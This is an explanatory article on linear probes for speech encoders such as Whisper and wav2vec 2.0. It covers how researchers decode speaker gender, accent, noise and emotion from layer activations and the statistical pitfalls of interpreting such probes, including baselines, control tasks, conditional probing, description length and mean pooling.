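# Linear probes on speech encoders: decoding speaker, noise and emotion, and what the results show

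## Speech encoders and the linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network without changing the network. If the classifier can predict some property of the input from the activations, the activations carry information about that property. In speech research the network is usually a speech encoder, the part of a speech model that turns audio into a sequence of vectors. Researchers often probe for properties the model was not trained to predict, such as who is speaking, how noisy the room is, or whether the speaker sounds angry. Training a probe is quick and takes little compute. Interpreting its score takes more care, and requires first knowing what the probe receives as input.

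### From a recording to a stack of vectors

Whisper, a family of speech recognition models that OpenAI released in 2022, is a convenient example because many probing studies use it. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) built it as a Transformer, a network whose layers let every position in a sequence use information from every other position. It has an encoder that processes the audio and a decoder that writes the text.

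Whisper processes sound in windows of 30 seconds. At 16,000 samples per second, each window is a list of 480,000 numbers. Whisper first turns this list into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. Every 10 milliseconds, it takes a slice 25 milliseconds long and measures the energy in 80 frequency bands on a logarithmic scale. This gives 3,000 columns of 80 numbers. Two small convolution layers follow, each computing a new column from three neighbouring ones. The second layer moves two columns at a time, which halves the number of columns to 1,500. Each of these columns is a frame, one time step of 20 milliseconds.

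The frames then pass through the stack of Transformer layers. The large model has 32 layers and represents each frame as a vector of 1,280 numbers. Each layer computes an update to each frame's vector from all the frames in the window and adds it to that vector. A frame at layer 20 therefore still corresponds to a particular point in time, but its vector can depend on anything in the 30-second window. A probe works on the outputs of these layers, called activations. For one window, a single layer outputs 1,500 × 1,280, or 1.92 million, numbers, eight times as many as in the spectrogram.

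### What the training rewards

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with transcripts. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together so that the decoder predicts the transcript piece by piece. The targets also include the language, the start and end times of each caption, and a marker for segments without speech, but no labels for the speaker, background noise level or emotion.

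Whisper's training data did include speaker identity in one way, because many internet transcripts name the person talking. Early Whisper models therefore produced plausible but almost always wrong names. Radford and colleagues stopped this by briefly fine-tuning the models on transcripts without such names. The fine-tuning changed the decoder's output, but they did not examine whether it also changed what information the encoder's activations carry about the voice.

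Self-supervised models learn from audio alone. In wav2vec 2.0, which Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, introduced, a convolutional network turns the raw waveform into one vector about every 20 milliseconds. The training procedure then hides roughly 49% of these time steps from a Transformer of 12 or 24 layers. For each hidden step t, the Transformer produces a vector c_t, and the training loss compares it with the true content of that step, q_t, and with 100 distractors:

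loss = −log [ exp(sim(c_t, q_t)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(c_t, q)/κ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, κ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and the sum runs over the true candidate and the distractors. The loss is small when c_t points in nearly the same direction as q_t and away from the rest. The distractors come from other hidden steps of the same recording, so the candidates normally share one voice and one room, and recognising the speaker is not enough to pick out the right one.

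It is hard to predict from these objectives what the encoder will keep, so researchers measure it. Transcription seems to favour discarding the speaker's voice, because two people who read the same sentence should get the same transcript. But the same vowel sounds different from different speakers, and an encoder that represents the voice could correct for that. Representing the voice might also help wav2vec 2.0 predict what a hidden stretch of speech sounds like.

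### The probe and its procedure

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name and its usual form. Take a vector h of d activations and a property with k possible values, or classes. The probe consists of a matrix W with k rows and d columns and a list b of k offsets:

logits = Wh + b

Each row of W gives a weighted sum of the activations, which is the logit z for one class, and the probe predicts the class with the largest logit. For training, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j), and the cross-entropy loss for one example is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. If the logits for "female" and "male" are 2.0 and 0.5, the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, so the loss is 0.20 for a female speaker and 1.70 for a male one. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average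 loss.

With two classes, only the difference between the two weighted sums matters, so the probe divides activation space with a flat boundary and predicts one class on each side. For a Whisper vector of 1,280 numbers, the probe has 2,562 adjustable values, compared with about 1.5 billion in the large model. An MLP probe adds at least one hidden layer and can draw curved boundaries. Alain and Bengio note that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. They also block the training signal from passing back into the network, and compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points.

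*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman et al., 2025), a study of Whisper, illustrates the whole procedure. The researchers asked whether a speaker's gender is linearly decodable, meaning that a linear probe can predict it above the relevant baseline on unseen data. They froze the weights of whisper-large-v3, a later release of the large model, ran recordings from LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobook readings, through the encoder, and extracted the output of one layer. A probe of this kind needs a single vector per recording, so they averaged the frames over time (mean pooling), which discards the order of events, among other information. They fitted the probe on 2,000 labelled recordings and tested it on 500 others, then repeated the process with a new probe for each of the remaining encoder layers.

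Probes need to be tested on separate data because training accuracy can mislead. In the AAAI 2026 version of their paper, Glazer and colleagues report both training and test accuracy for probes trained on Whisper's decoder to distinguish good transcriptions from badly failed ones. The layer 10 probe classified 83.8% of training examples and 90.0% of test examples correctly. At layer 15, training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was 88.9%, so layer 15 would look far better if judged by training accuracy alone. The experiment had only a few hundred recordings, and with so many activations per recording, a linear probe can fit chance patterns in the training set.

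### Reading a layer curve

Plotting test accuracy against depth gives a layer curve. For gender, Glazer and colleagues found 55.5% at layer 0, the input to the stack, and a peak of 94.6% at layer 25. For clean against noisy recordings, with LibriSpeech's own "clean" and "other" sets standing in for the two conditions, accuracy went from 58.4% at layer 0 to 90.0% at layer 27. They give more of the curve for accent, where the probe chose among four groups of English speakers:

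| Encoder layer | All four | New Zealand | Welsh | South African | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.5% | 38% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| 10 | 63.0% | 48% | 70% | 66% | 68% |
| 15 | 64.5% | 56% | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| 20 | 79.0% | 74% | 94% | 74% | 74% |
| 25 | 82.5% | 84% | 98% | 68% | 80% |
| 28 | 80.5% | 88% | 96% | 60% | 78% |
| 31 | 78.5% | 82% | 96% | 64% | 72% |

Random guessing among four equally common accents would give 25% accuracy, so even layer 5 is far above chance. Most of the gain comes between layers 15 and 20. Not every accent follows the average, however. Accuracy for New Zealand speakers keeps rising until layer 28, while accuracy for South African speakers peaks at layer 20 and then drops by as much as 14 points.

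These figures are hard to reconcile with the main text of the same paper, which reports 97.0% at layer 22 on 337 test recordings. The table skips layer 22, but it would be odd for accuracy to reach 97.0% there when it is 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25. Every per-accent figure in the table is an even whole number, which is what 50 test recordings per accent would produce, so the table probably comes from a different test set. If that set had 200 recordings, the sampling error on each overall figure is nearly three points, and the small decline after layer 25 may be noise. Picking the best layer using the same test data also slightly inflates the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, recommend reporting the trend across layers as well as the peak, and checking that the findings hold across random seeds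 and data splits.

Chance accuracy depends only on the number of classes. In *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?*, Wang, Qian and Yu (2025) give it as 50% for a two-way task, 25% for four classes of recording length and 16.7% for six telephone handsets. Chance is a fair baseline when the classes are about equally common. When they are not, a classifier can score above chance by ignoring the activations and always naming the most common class. That score is called the majority-class baseline.

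*Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors* (Raj, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) tested for gender on data from 49 men and 13 women. Always answering "male" would score 79% if every speaker contributed equally. Raj and colleagues gave errors on the rarer class more weight in training, and their best embeddings reached close to 99%. That is well above the 79% baseline, but an accuracy of 80% would have meant almost nothing. Glazer and colleagues call their 55.5% at layer 0 random performance, but they do not give the proportion of men and women in the test set, so the exact baseline is unknown. The rise to 94.6% is too big for this to matter much.

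### From image models to speech recognition

Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a widely used one, their probes misclassified 99% of images at the raw input and 31% at the last block, and the error fell at almost every step in between. Language researchers had already used similar probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces them to 2015 studies of word vectors.

Early probes on speech targeted speaker embeddings, single vectors computed from a whole recording to recognise the speaker. The paper by Wang and colleagues is from this period despite the date on its current copy, since Raj and colleagues cited it in 2019. It compared three types of embedding on eight properties. Probes predicted the handset from all three well above the 16.7% chance level, although a speaker recognition system would do better without that information. Raj and colleagues extended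 the approach to x-vectors, a newer embedding from a deep network, and included a test for added noise, music or background voices. When they trained the embedding network on artificially noisy speech, the probe identified the type of disturbance less accurately.

Both studies mostly used a small MLP probe, so their scores do not show what a linear rule could have recovered. The test data of Raj and colleagues also may not have been fully unseen. They included each recording in four versions, one clean and three disturbed, and held out 10% of the data for testing. They do not say whether they kept the four versions together. If they did not, many test items had near-copies in the training set. *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-related Tasks* (2022) continued this line of work, grouping the properties it probed into identity, spoken content and recording channel.

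Glazer and colleagues applied linear probes to speech recognition models, and also ran experiments that altered activations and observed the transcript. By 2026, expectations for the method had become more modest. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for forming hypotheses and detecting sensitive information, but argue that a probe alone does not explain a mechanism.

### Three questions to keep apart

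Wang and colleagues based their method on the principle that a classifier's accuracy reflects the extent to which an embedding encodes a property. That principle conflates several things that don't always occur together.

The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, limits how much information an encoder layer can contain. If Y is computed from X, and Z from Y alone, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. Each encoder layer is computed from the one below it, so any information about a speaker's gender in layer 25 of Whisper was already present at layer 0. The probe's accuracy still rose from 55.5% at layer 0 to 94.6% at layer 25.

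Those layers differ in how easily a linear rule can recover the information once the frames have been averaged. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the raw computer code of the image file. The code holds at least as much information, but someone who had to run from the lion could use only the photograph. A layer curve therefore shows how accessible the information is. High accuracy on unseen data, well above the baseline, shows that the information is present and that a linear rule can recover it, though the probe may have picked up something that merely varies with the label. If accuracy is low, the information may still be there in another form, and Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" among the conclusions that a failed probe cannot support.

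A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Belinkov notes that the probe is trained separately, after the network, and that its training doesn't involve the network's own task. Activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Whisper's task is to produce a transcript, and the transcript of a sentence should be the same whether a man or a woman reads it. A gender probe could reach 94.6% accuracy whether the decoder depends heavily on the speaker's voice or ignores it.

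## What linear separability can and cannot establish

By the data processing inequality, the rise in Whisper's gender curve cannot be a gain in information. Mutual information, the usual measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, makes this exact. For a label Y and activations R,

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. With equal numbers of men and women, H(Y) is one bit. For successive layers, the inequality is I(Y; audio) ≥ I(Y; layer 1) ≥ I(Y; layer 2), and so on.

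In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Two different sentences almost never produce identical vectors, so with unlimited computing power the sentence could be recovered from its vectors. The vectors must therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same reasoning applies to a speech encoder. As long as no two recordings produce the same frames, the frames at every layer contain all the information about the speaker that the spectrogram does, and a plot of mutual information against depth would be flat.

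### Information that a linear probe can use

A flat line is no help in comparing layers, so a useful measure has to take account of how hard the information is to extract. Xu and colleagues proposed one in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Choose a family V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes. Then define

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | R) that any f in V can reach

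I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

where f(Y | R) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it is the information a linear probe can use, and a probe's loss on unseen data estimates it. A gender probe with an average test loss of 0.20, or 0.29 bits, has used about 0.71 of the one bit available.

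Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information with intercepted enemy messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but they are useless until someone deciphers them, and deciphering creates usable information. Xu and colleagues describe this as invalidating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) words it more carefully, saying that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. Usable information can therefore rise with depth while mutual information stays level or falls, and a rising layer curve records the rise in usable information.

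It can also be zero when the mutual information is complete. Suppose each clip has two speakers. Activation a is +1 if the first speaker is a woman and −1 if the first speaker is a man, and activation b does the same for the second speaker. The label is whether the two speakers have the same gender.

| First speaker | Second speaker | a | b | Same gender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Woman | +1 | +1 | Yes |
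| Man | Man | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| Woman | Man | +1 | −1 | No |
| Man | Woman | −1 | +1 | No |

A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c, which should be positive for "yes" and negative for "no". The two "yes" rows require w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c > 0, and adding them gives c > 0. The two "no" rows require w₁ − w₂ + c < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, and adding them gives c < 0. Since c can't be both positive and negative, no linear probe can classify all four rows correctly. This is the XOR problem, the standard example of a pattern that no straight line can separate. If the four combinations are equally common, cross-entropy loss is lowest when w₁, w₂ and c are all zero, so the trained probe gives every clip a 50% chance of "yes".

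An MLP probe with two hidden units can decode whether two speakers' genders match. If a and b are the speakers' genders, coded as +1 or −1, one unit computes max(0, a + b) and the other max(0, −a − b). Their sum is 2 when the genders match and 0 when they differ. If the next encoder layer computed those two quantities, a linear probe's accuracy would jump from chance to 100% at that layer without any gain in information, because each speaker's gender was already linearly decodable. A failed linear probe is therefore evidence that the information isn't linearly decodable, but only weak evidence that it is missing.

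### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

The opposite risk is that a linear probe separates labels that mean nothing. How easily this happens depends on the number of recordings and the number of activations, and Thomas Cover worked out the count in 1965. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, meaning that no flat boundary passes through more than d of them. The number of two-class labellings that some linear boundary reproduces is

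2 × [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In two dimensions, three points have 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8 separable labellings, which is all of them. Four points have 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two missing ones are the XOR labelling and its reverse.

Dividing by the total of 2^N labellings gives a fraction with a simple meaning: it equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d heads. For the 1,280 activations of a Whisper frame vector or of an average over frames, the fractions are:

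| Recordings | Share of all labellings that a linear probe can fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| up to 1,281 | 100% |
| 2,000 | all but fewer than one in 10³⁰ |
| 2,400 | 99.95% |
| 2,562 | 50% |
| 2,700 | 0.4% |

For recordings in general position in a 1,280-dimensional space, the fraction of two-class labellings that a linear probe with a bias term can separate equals the probability of getting at most 1,280 heads from a fair coin, tossed one time fewer than there are recordings. With 1,281 recordings there are 1,280 tosses, so the probe can separate every labelling. With 2,000 recordings it can separate almost all of them, because failure corresponds to at least 1,281 heads in 1,999 tosses, which is more than twelve standard deviations above the average. With 2,562 recordings there are 2,561 tosses, and by symmetry the probe can separate half of the labellings.

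Glazer and colleagues trained their gender probe on 2,000 recordings. If they had assigned the labels "female" and "male" by coin toss, some linear boundary would almost certainly still have separated the two groups perfectly. Training may fail to find that boundary, especially if it penalises large weights or stops early, and real activations may vary so little in most directions that the boundary needs very large weights. Training accuracy might therefore fall below 100%, but a high training accuracy still isn't evidence that the activations encode gender. A probe trained on the coin-toss labels would score about 50% on new recordings, so the evidence has to come from the test set.

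Theory offers little help in avoiding this. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a textbook bound on how far a trained classifier's accuracy can be from that of the best classifier in its family. For 65,536 training examples and 4,096 activations, it puts the gap at no more than 0.039, but this calculation takes the number of possible probes to be 2³² × 4,097. A probe has 4,097 weights, each with 2³² possible values, so the number should be (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷, which raises the bound to about 1.7. Two accuracies can't differ by more than 1, so the corrected bound rules out nothing. The error doesn't affect the paper's experiments, in which the recommended dataset sizes gave an above 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two probes in every case study.

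### How precise a test score is

A score of 94.6% on 500 test recordings means 473 correct answers. If the recordings were independent draws, the standard error would be

√(0.946 × 0.054 / 500) = 0.010

or one percentage point. The usual 95% interval extends about two points either way, from 92.6% to 96.6%.

Recordings in a speech corpus are rarely independent, because each speaker contributes several. A probe that misclassifies a woman with a low voice in one clip will probably do so in most of her clips. If every speaker has m clips, and errors on two clips by the same speaker have a correlation of ρ, then n clips provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the 500 clips come from 40 speakers and ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 74 independent clips, and the interval widens to about five points either way. If the probe always got all of a speaker's clips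 right or all of them wrong, the effective sample size would be 40, and the interval would be seven points either way. Adding more clips by the same speakers hardly narrows the interval. Resampling whole speakers gives a fair estimate of the error.

Choosing the layer with the highest test accuracy biases the reported accuracy upward. If all 32 layers had the same true accuracy and independent errors, the best one would on average score about two standard errors above that accuracy, or two points in this example. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes on the same clips, so the real bias is smaller but not zero. Choosing the layer on a separate validation set removes it.

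A permutation test accounts for both the search over layers and the training of the probe. The researcher shuffles the labels, reassigning them between whole speakers when the label is a speaker trait, then retrains the probe on every layer and records the best score. After many repeats, the best score with the real labels has to beat nearly all of the shuffled ones. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) measured the effect of retraining in simulations of probes on language models. When there was no signal to find, a test that resampled the items but kept the trained probe fixed gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a permutation test that refitted the probe.

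Comparing two layers calls for a different calculation, because both probes see the same test clips. Zhu and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores the clips that both probes get right or both get wrong. If probe A alone is right on n_A clips and probe B alone on n_B, the statistic is

χ² = (n_A − n_B)² / (n_A + n_B)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Say one layer scores 94.6% on 500 clips and another 93.0%, a difference of eight clips. If the split is 20 against 12, χ² is 64/32 = 2.0, and the two layers can't be told apart. The test also treats clips as independent, so it is too generous when there are few speakers.

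Even a significant rise in accuracy from one layer to the next may be due to something other than the property being probed. In real language models, Braun found that baseline accuracy varied with depth by up to 29.1 points when the two sets of text came from different periods. Across six comparisons, it varied more with depth when the texts differed more in surface features. In speech, if the noisy recordings were also made with different microphones from the clean ones, the layer curve for "noise" may have the same shape as a curve for microphone type.

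### Control tasks

Even high test accuracy can come from memorising if the training and test sets share something that determines the label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this for ELMo, a language model with two layers that combine words with their context. Their probes assigned each word in a news corpus one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. A probe could do well by identifying the word and applying the tag it had in training. To measure how well probes can do this, they created a control task, in which each distinct word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

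| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The MLP probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 points on the random ones. Dropout, which restrains a classifier by switching off random units during training, barely changed this. Shrinking the hidden layer or training on fewer sentences worked much better.

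In a control task for speech, random labels can be assigned by speaker rather than by word. For a gender probe, each speaker gets one of two labels at random, all of that speaker's clips share the label, and the same probe is trained to predict it. If each speaker has clips in both the training and test sets, the control accuracy measures how well the probe can recognise voices from training and assign the labels it learned for them. If gender accuracy were 95% and control accuracy 90%, the gender result would be weak evidence that the probe had learned anything general about gender.

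A linear probe on a speech encoder isn't automatically selective. A news corpus has tens of thousands of distinct words, far more than the number of activations, so a linear probe can't fit a separate random tag for each word. But a speech corpus may have only 40 or 200 speakers. If each speaker's clips form a tight cluster, each cluster behaves like a single point, and by Cover's count, every possible labelling of up to 1,281 such points has a linear boundary that fits it.

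A speaker-disjoint split, in which no speaker occurs in both the training and test sets, prevents this. It also makes the control task uninformative, because a probe can't predict randomly assigned labels better than chance for speakers it wasn't trained on. Control accuracy is then at chance by construction, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. The random-speaker control is therefore mainly useful for measuring how misleading a shared-speaker result might be.

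For properties that vary within a speaker, such as emotion, a better control is to shuffle the labels within each speaker. A probe that relies only on certain actors having recorded more angry clips would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this kind of control to language models, probing them at successive positions in a chain of reasoning, where position alone predicts part of the label. One control gives every position a fixed random label. The other shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position, which preserves how often each label occurs there but removes any other relation between labels and examples. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this shuffle, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability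 that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) unintentionally exposed a weakness in control tasks. The paper replaces the trained classifier with a prompt to the language model. This probe scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The control task probably fails here because it assumes that activations cannot encode random labels. If activations identify a word, a lookup table can convert them into the word's random tag, so in that sense they do encode it. Similarly, an encoder that represents voices well will give a high score on random speaker labels, and that score reflects the encoder as much as the probe. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit word-level properties,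 but that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Whole recordings pose a similar problem unless they can be grouped in an obvious way, such as by speaker, so that each group gets a random label.

### Subtracting what was already easy to read

Hewitt and Liang also found that selectivity can reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, so the first seemed to represent parts of speech better, but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). They attributed this to the probe getting some of its accuracy from identifying the word, which is easier from the first layer.

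Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, tested the explanation directly. The obvious approach is to train one probe on a baseline B, here the word vectors that enter the network, and another on the layer, and subtract. This penalises a layer for losing information that was already in the baseline. Their method gives the baseline to both probes:

score = performance on [B, layer] − performance on [B, zeros]

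The remainder is the layer's contribution beyond B. With the simple subtraction, ELMo's first layer provided 0.20 bits about the part of speech and its second 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which roughly halved the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer language model, part-of-speech information seemed to decay towards the top, but only the information already available in the input decayed. Conditional probing did not change the results for sentiment or for names of people and places.

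Speech researchers could use the same design on a suspected confound. To test whether an encoder layer carries information about anger beyond loudness, they would use the clip's average loudness as B. The subtraction removes only what the chosen type of probe can extract from B, so if anger depended nonlinearly on loudness, a linear probe's result for the layer could still include some of loudness's effect.

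Another baseline uses the same architecture with random weights. An untrained network can preserve most of its input, and probes often do well on it. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent network, and a linear probe on the output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, 0.3 points below ELMo's trained second layer. The untrained network's selectivity was lower, at 20.6 against 31.4, which suggests that its probe relied more on recognising words. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. On a task about grammatical links between words, with a different probe, the second layer scored 84.5% and the untrained network 79.9%.

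Belinkov lists several studies that use untrained encoders as baselines, including one from 2020 by Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi on models of spoken language. The baseline is particularly important for speaker gender, because pitch is already visible in the spectrogram and an untrained encoder may preserve enough of it for a linear probe to use. If a probe reached 85% on the untrained encoder and 95% on the trained one, training would account for ten points, and the audio and architecture for the rest.

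### Counting the effort

All these controls look at the accuracy a probe ends up with. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also count the effort needed to get there. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first small block without any help from a model, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, which costs −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on. The total is the online codelength:

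L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i+1 | activations of block i+1)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Each probe encodes a block it wasn't trained on, so memorising its training data doesn't shorten the code.

Suppose there are 2,000 clips and two classes, and Alice sends the first 125 labels at one bit each. With encoder A, the probe gives the correct label a typical probability of 0.9 after those 125 clips, so the other 1,875 labels take 0.152 bits each, for a total of 410 bits. With encoder B, the typical probability is 0.55 for the next 125 clips, 0.6 for the following 250, 0.75 for the 500 after that, and 0.9 for the final 1,000, for a total of 777 bits. Both probes do equally well on the final 1,000 clips, but the pattern in A is much easier to learn.

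Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, using an MLP probe that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but it needs far more bits to encode the random tags. At layer 1 the two accuracies are less than six points apart, while the codelengths differ by a factor of five. A second measure of codelength, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, led to the same conclusions. Codelength also stayed stable across ten probe settings. For speaker traits, each block should contain new speakers, or the probe can again save bits by recognising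 voices.

### Linear or more powerful probes

Researchers disagree about whether a probe should be simple at all. Alain and Bengio used linear probes, and Hewitt and Liang found linear ones the most selective. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most accurate probe one can train, however complex. Any probe q has a cross-entropy H_q(Y | R) at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty, so

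I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | R)

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the property, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the activations encoding the property, and a linear probe merely underestimates the information present. Proponents of this view also object to selectivity because the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

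The mathematics is right, but their experiments show how little it helps in practice. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information about part of speech than the word's identity does. Yet in six of the eleven languages the estimate for BERT was lower than for fastText, by 4.2% in Turkish, even though they trained 50 deep probes for each estimate and kept the best. They attributed this impossible result to limited training data and concluded that the field needs a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

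Hewitt and colleagues draw a different lesson from the data processing inequality. If mutual information can't distinguish a document from its encrypted copy, they argue, probing should estimate something else. The choice of a probe family then becomes a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores a property. Voita and Titov instead allow a large probe and penalize the effort it needs to decode the property. Part of the disagreement may also be smaller than it first appeared. Pimentel and colleagues had proposed replacing control tasks with a comparison between activations and a version of them reduced to the identity of the word. Belinkov reports that later work by Zhu and Rudzicz found the two criteria nearly equivalent in theory and in practice.

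The case against very powerful probes has since grown stronger. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues on a related method, which tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. If the mapping between network and algorithm is complex enough, even a randomly initialised network appears to implement the algorithm. Barez and colleagues advise using the least expressive probe that works, and being cautious about any property that only an MLP probe can decode.

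A linear probe is the better default for comparing the layers of a speech encoder, because the comparison is about how accessible a property is, and mutual information is the same or nearly the same in every layer. For checking whether stored activations reveal a speaker's identity, the strongest available probe is the right one, because an attacker won't be limited to linear classifiers. The test set should contain new speakers or new recordings, as the task requires. A Transformer layer can also use nonlinear patterns. It first takes weighted sums of its input, as a linear probe does, then passes some of them through hidden units much like those of an MLP probe. The next layer could therefore use the same-gender pattern in the two-speaker example, even though a linear probe scores 50% on it.

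## How averaging over time changes the result

Most probes for speaker, noise or emotion work on the average of a layer's frame vectors, as in the gender study by Glazer and colleagues. For a recording with frames h₁ to h_T, mean pooling computes

h̄ = (1/T) Σ h_t

and a linear probe on the result computes

W h̄ + b = (1/T) Σ (W h_t + b)

The two sides are equal because multiplying by W before or after averaging gives the same result, and the average of T copies of b is b. The probe's score for a recording is therefore the average of the scores the same probe would give each frame.

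This holds for logits but not for probabilities or votes. Suppose a gender probe's score is the "female" logit minus the "male" logit, and a recording has three frames with scores of +3, −1 and −1. The average score is +0.33, so the probe classifies the recording as "female", although a majority vote over the frames would give "male".

With an MLP probe, averaging the frames first can give a different result from averaging the probe's outputs. A hidden unit that computes max(0, x) turns frame values of +1 and −1 into 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but it turns their mean, 0, into 0. With a linear probe, researchers can apply weights learned from whole recordings to single frames and see which moments contributed to the answer. Those weights may not be the best ones for classifying single frames, though. Variation from frame to frame mostly cancels in the average, so training on averages does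 little to make the weights less sensitive to it.

### Many weak frames, one strong average

If a score varies between frames with a standard deviation of 1 and its mean is 0.5 higher for women than for men, the best threshold lies halfway between the means, 0.25 from each. A normally distributed score falls on the correct side of it 60% of the time. Averaging 25 independent frames leaves the gap at 0.5 but divides the standard deviation by √25 = 5. The threshold is then 1.25 standard deviations from each mean, and accuracy rises to 89%.

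Frames from one recording are not independent, because they share a voice, a microphone and often a vowel. The formula for several clips by one speaker also applies here, so n frames with a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.

| Frames averaged | Accuracy, independent frames | Accuracy, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 25 | 89% | 75% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 78% |
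| 300 (6 seconds) | over 99.99% | 78% |

With a correlation of 0.1 between frames, accuracy can't exceed 79%, however long the recording is. Averaging cancels out variation within a recording but not what all its frames share, such as an unusually low voice for a woman.

A probe can reach high accuracy on averaged activations even when each frame carries very little information. Accuracy also depends on clip length, so the same layer can score higher on ten-second clips than on two-second ones. When accuracy rises from one layer to the next, the classes may have moved further apart, or the frames may vary less around the same class means.

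In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) compared frame-level and pooled probes on three models of spoken language. The frame-level probe predicted which phoneme, or speech sound, a frame belonged to, while the pooled probe predicted which phonemes occurred anywhere in the utterance. One model was a Transformer for speech recognition. The other two were recurrent networks, which process frames in order and carry information from each to the next; one transcribed speech and the other matched spoken captions to images. The researchers also probed an untrained copy of each model with random weights.

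In the recurrent networks, the frame-level probe did nearly as well on the untrained copy as on the trained one. With pooled activations, the probe did better on the trained copy from the first recurrent layers onwards. If Chrupała and colleagues had used only frames, they would have concluded that training barely affects how these networks encode phonemes. The Transformer showed a clear effect of training with both methods.

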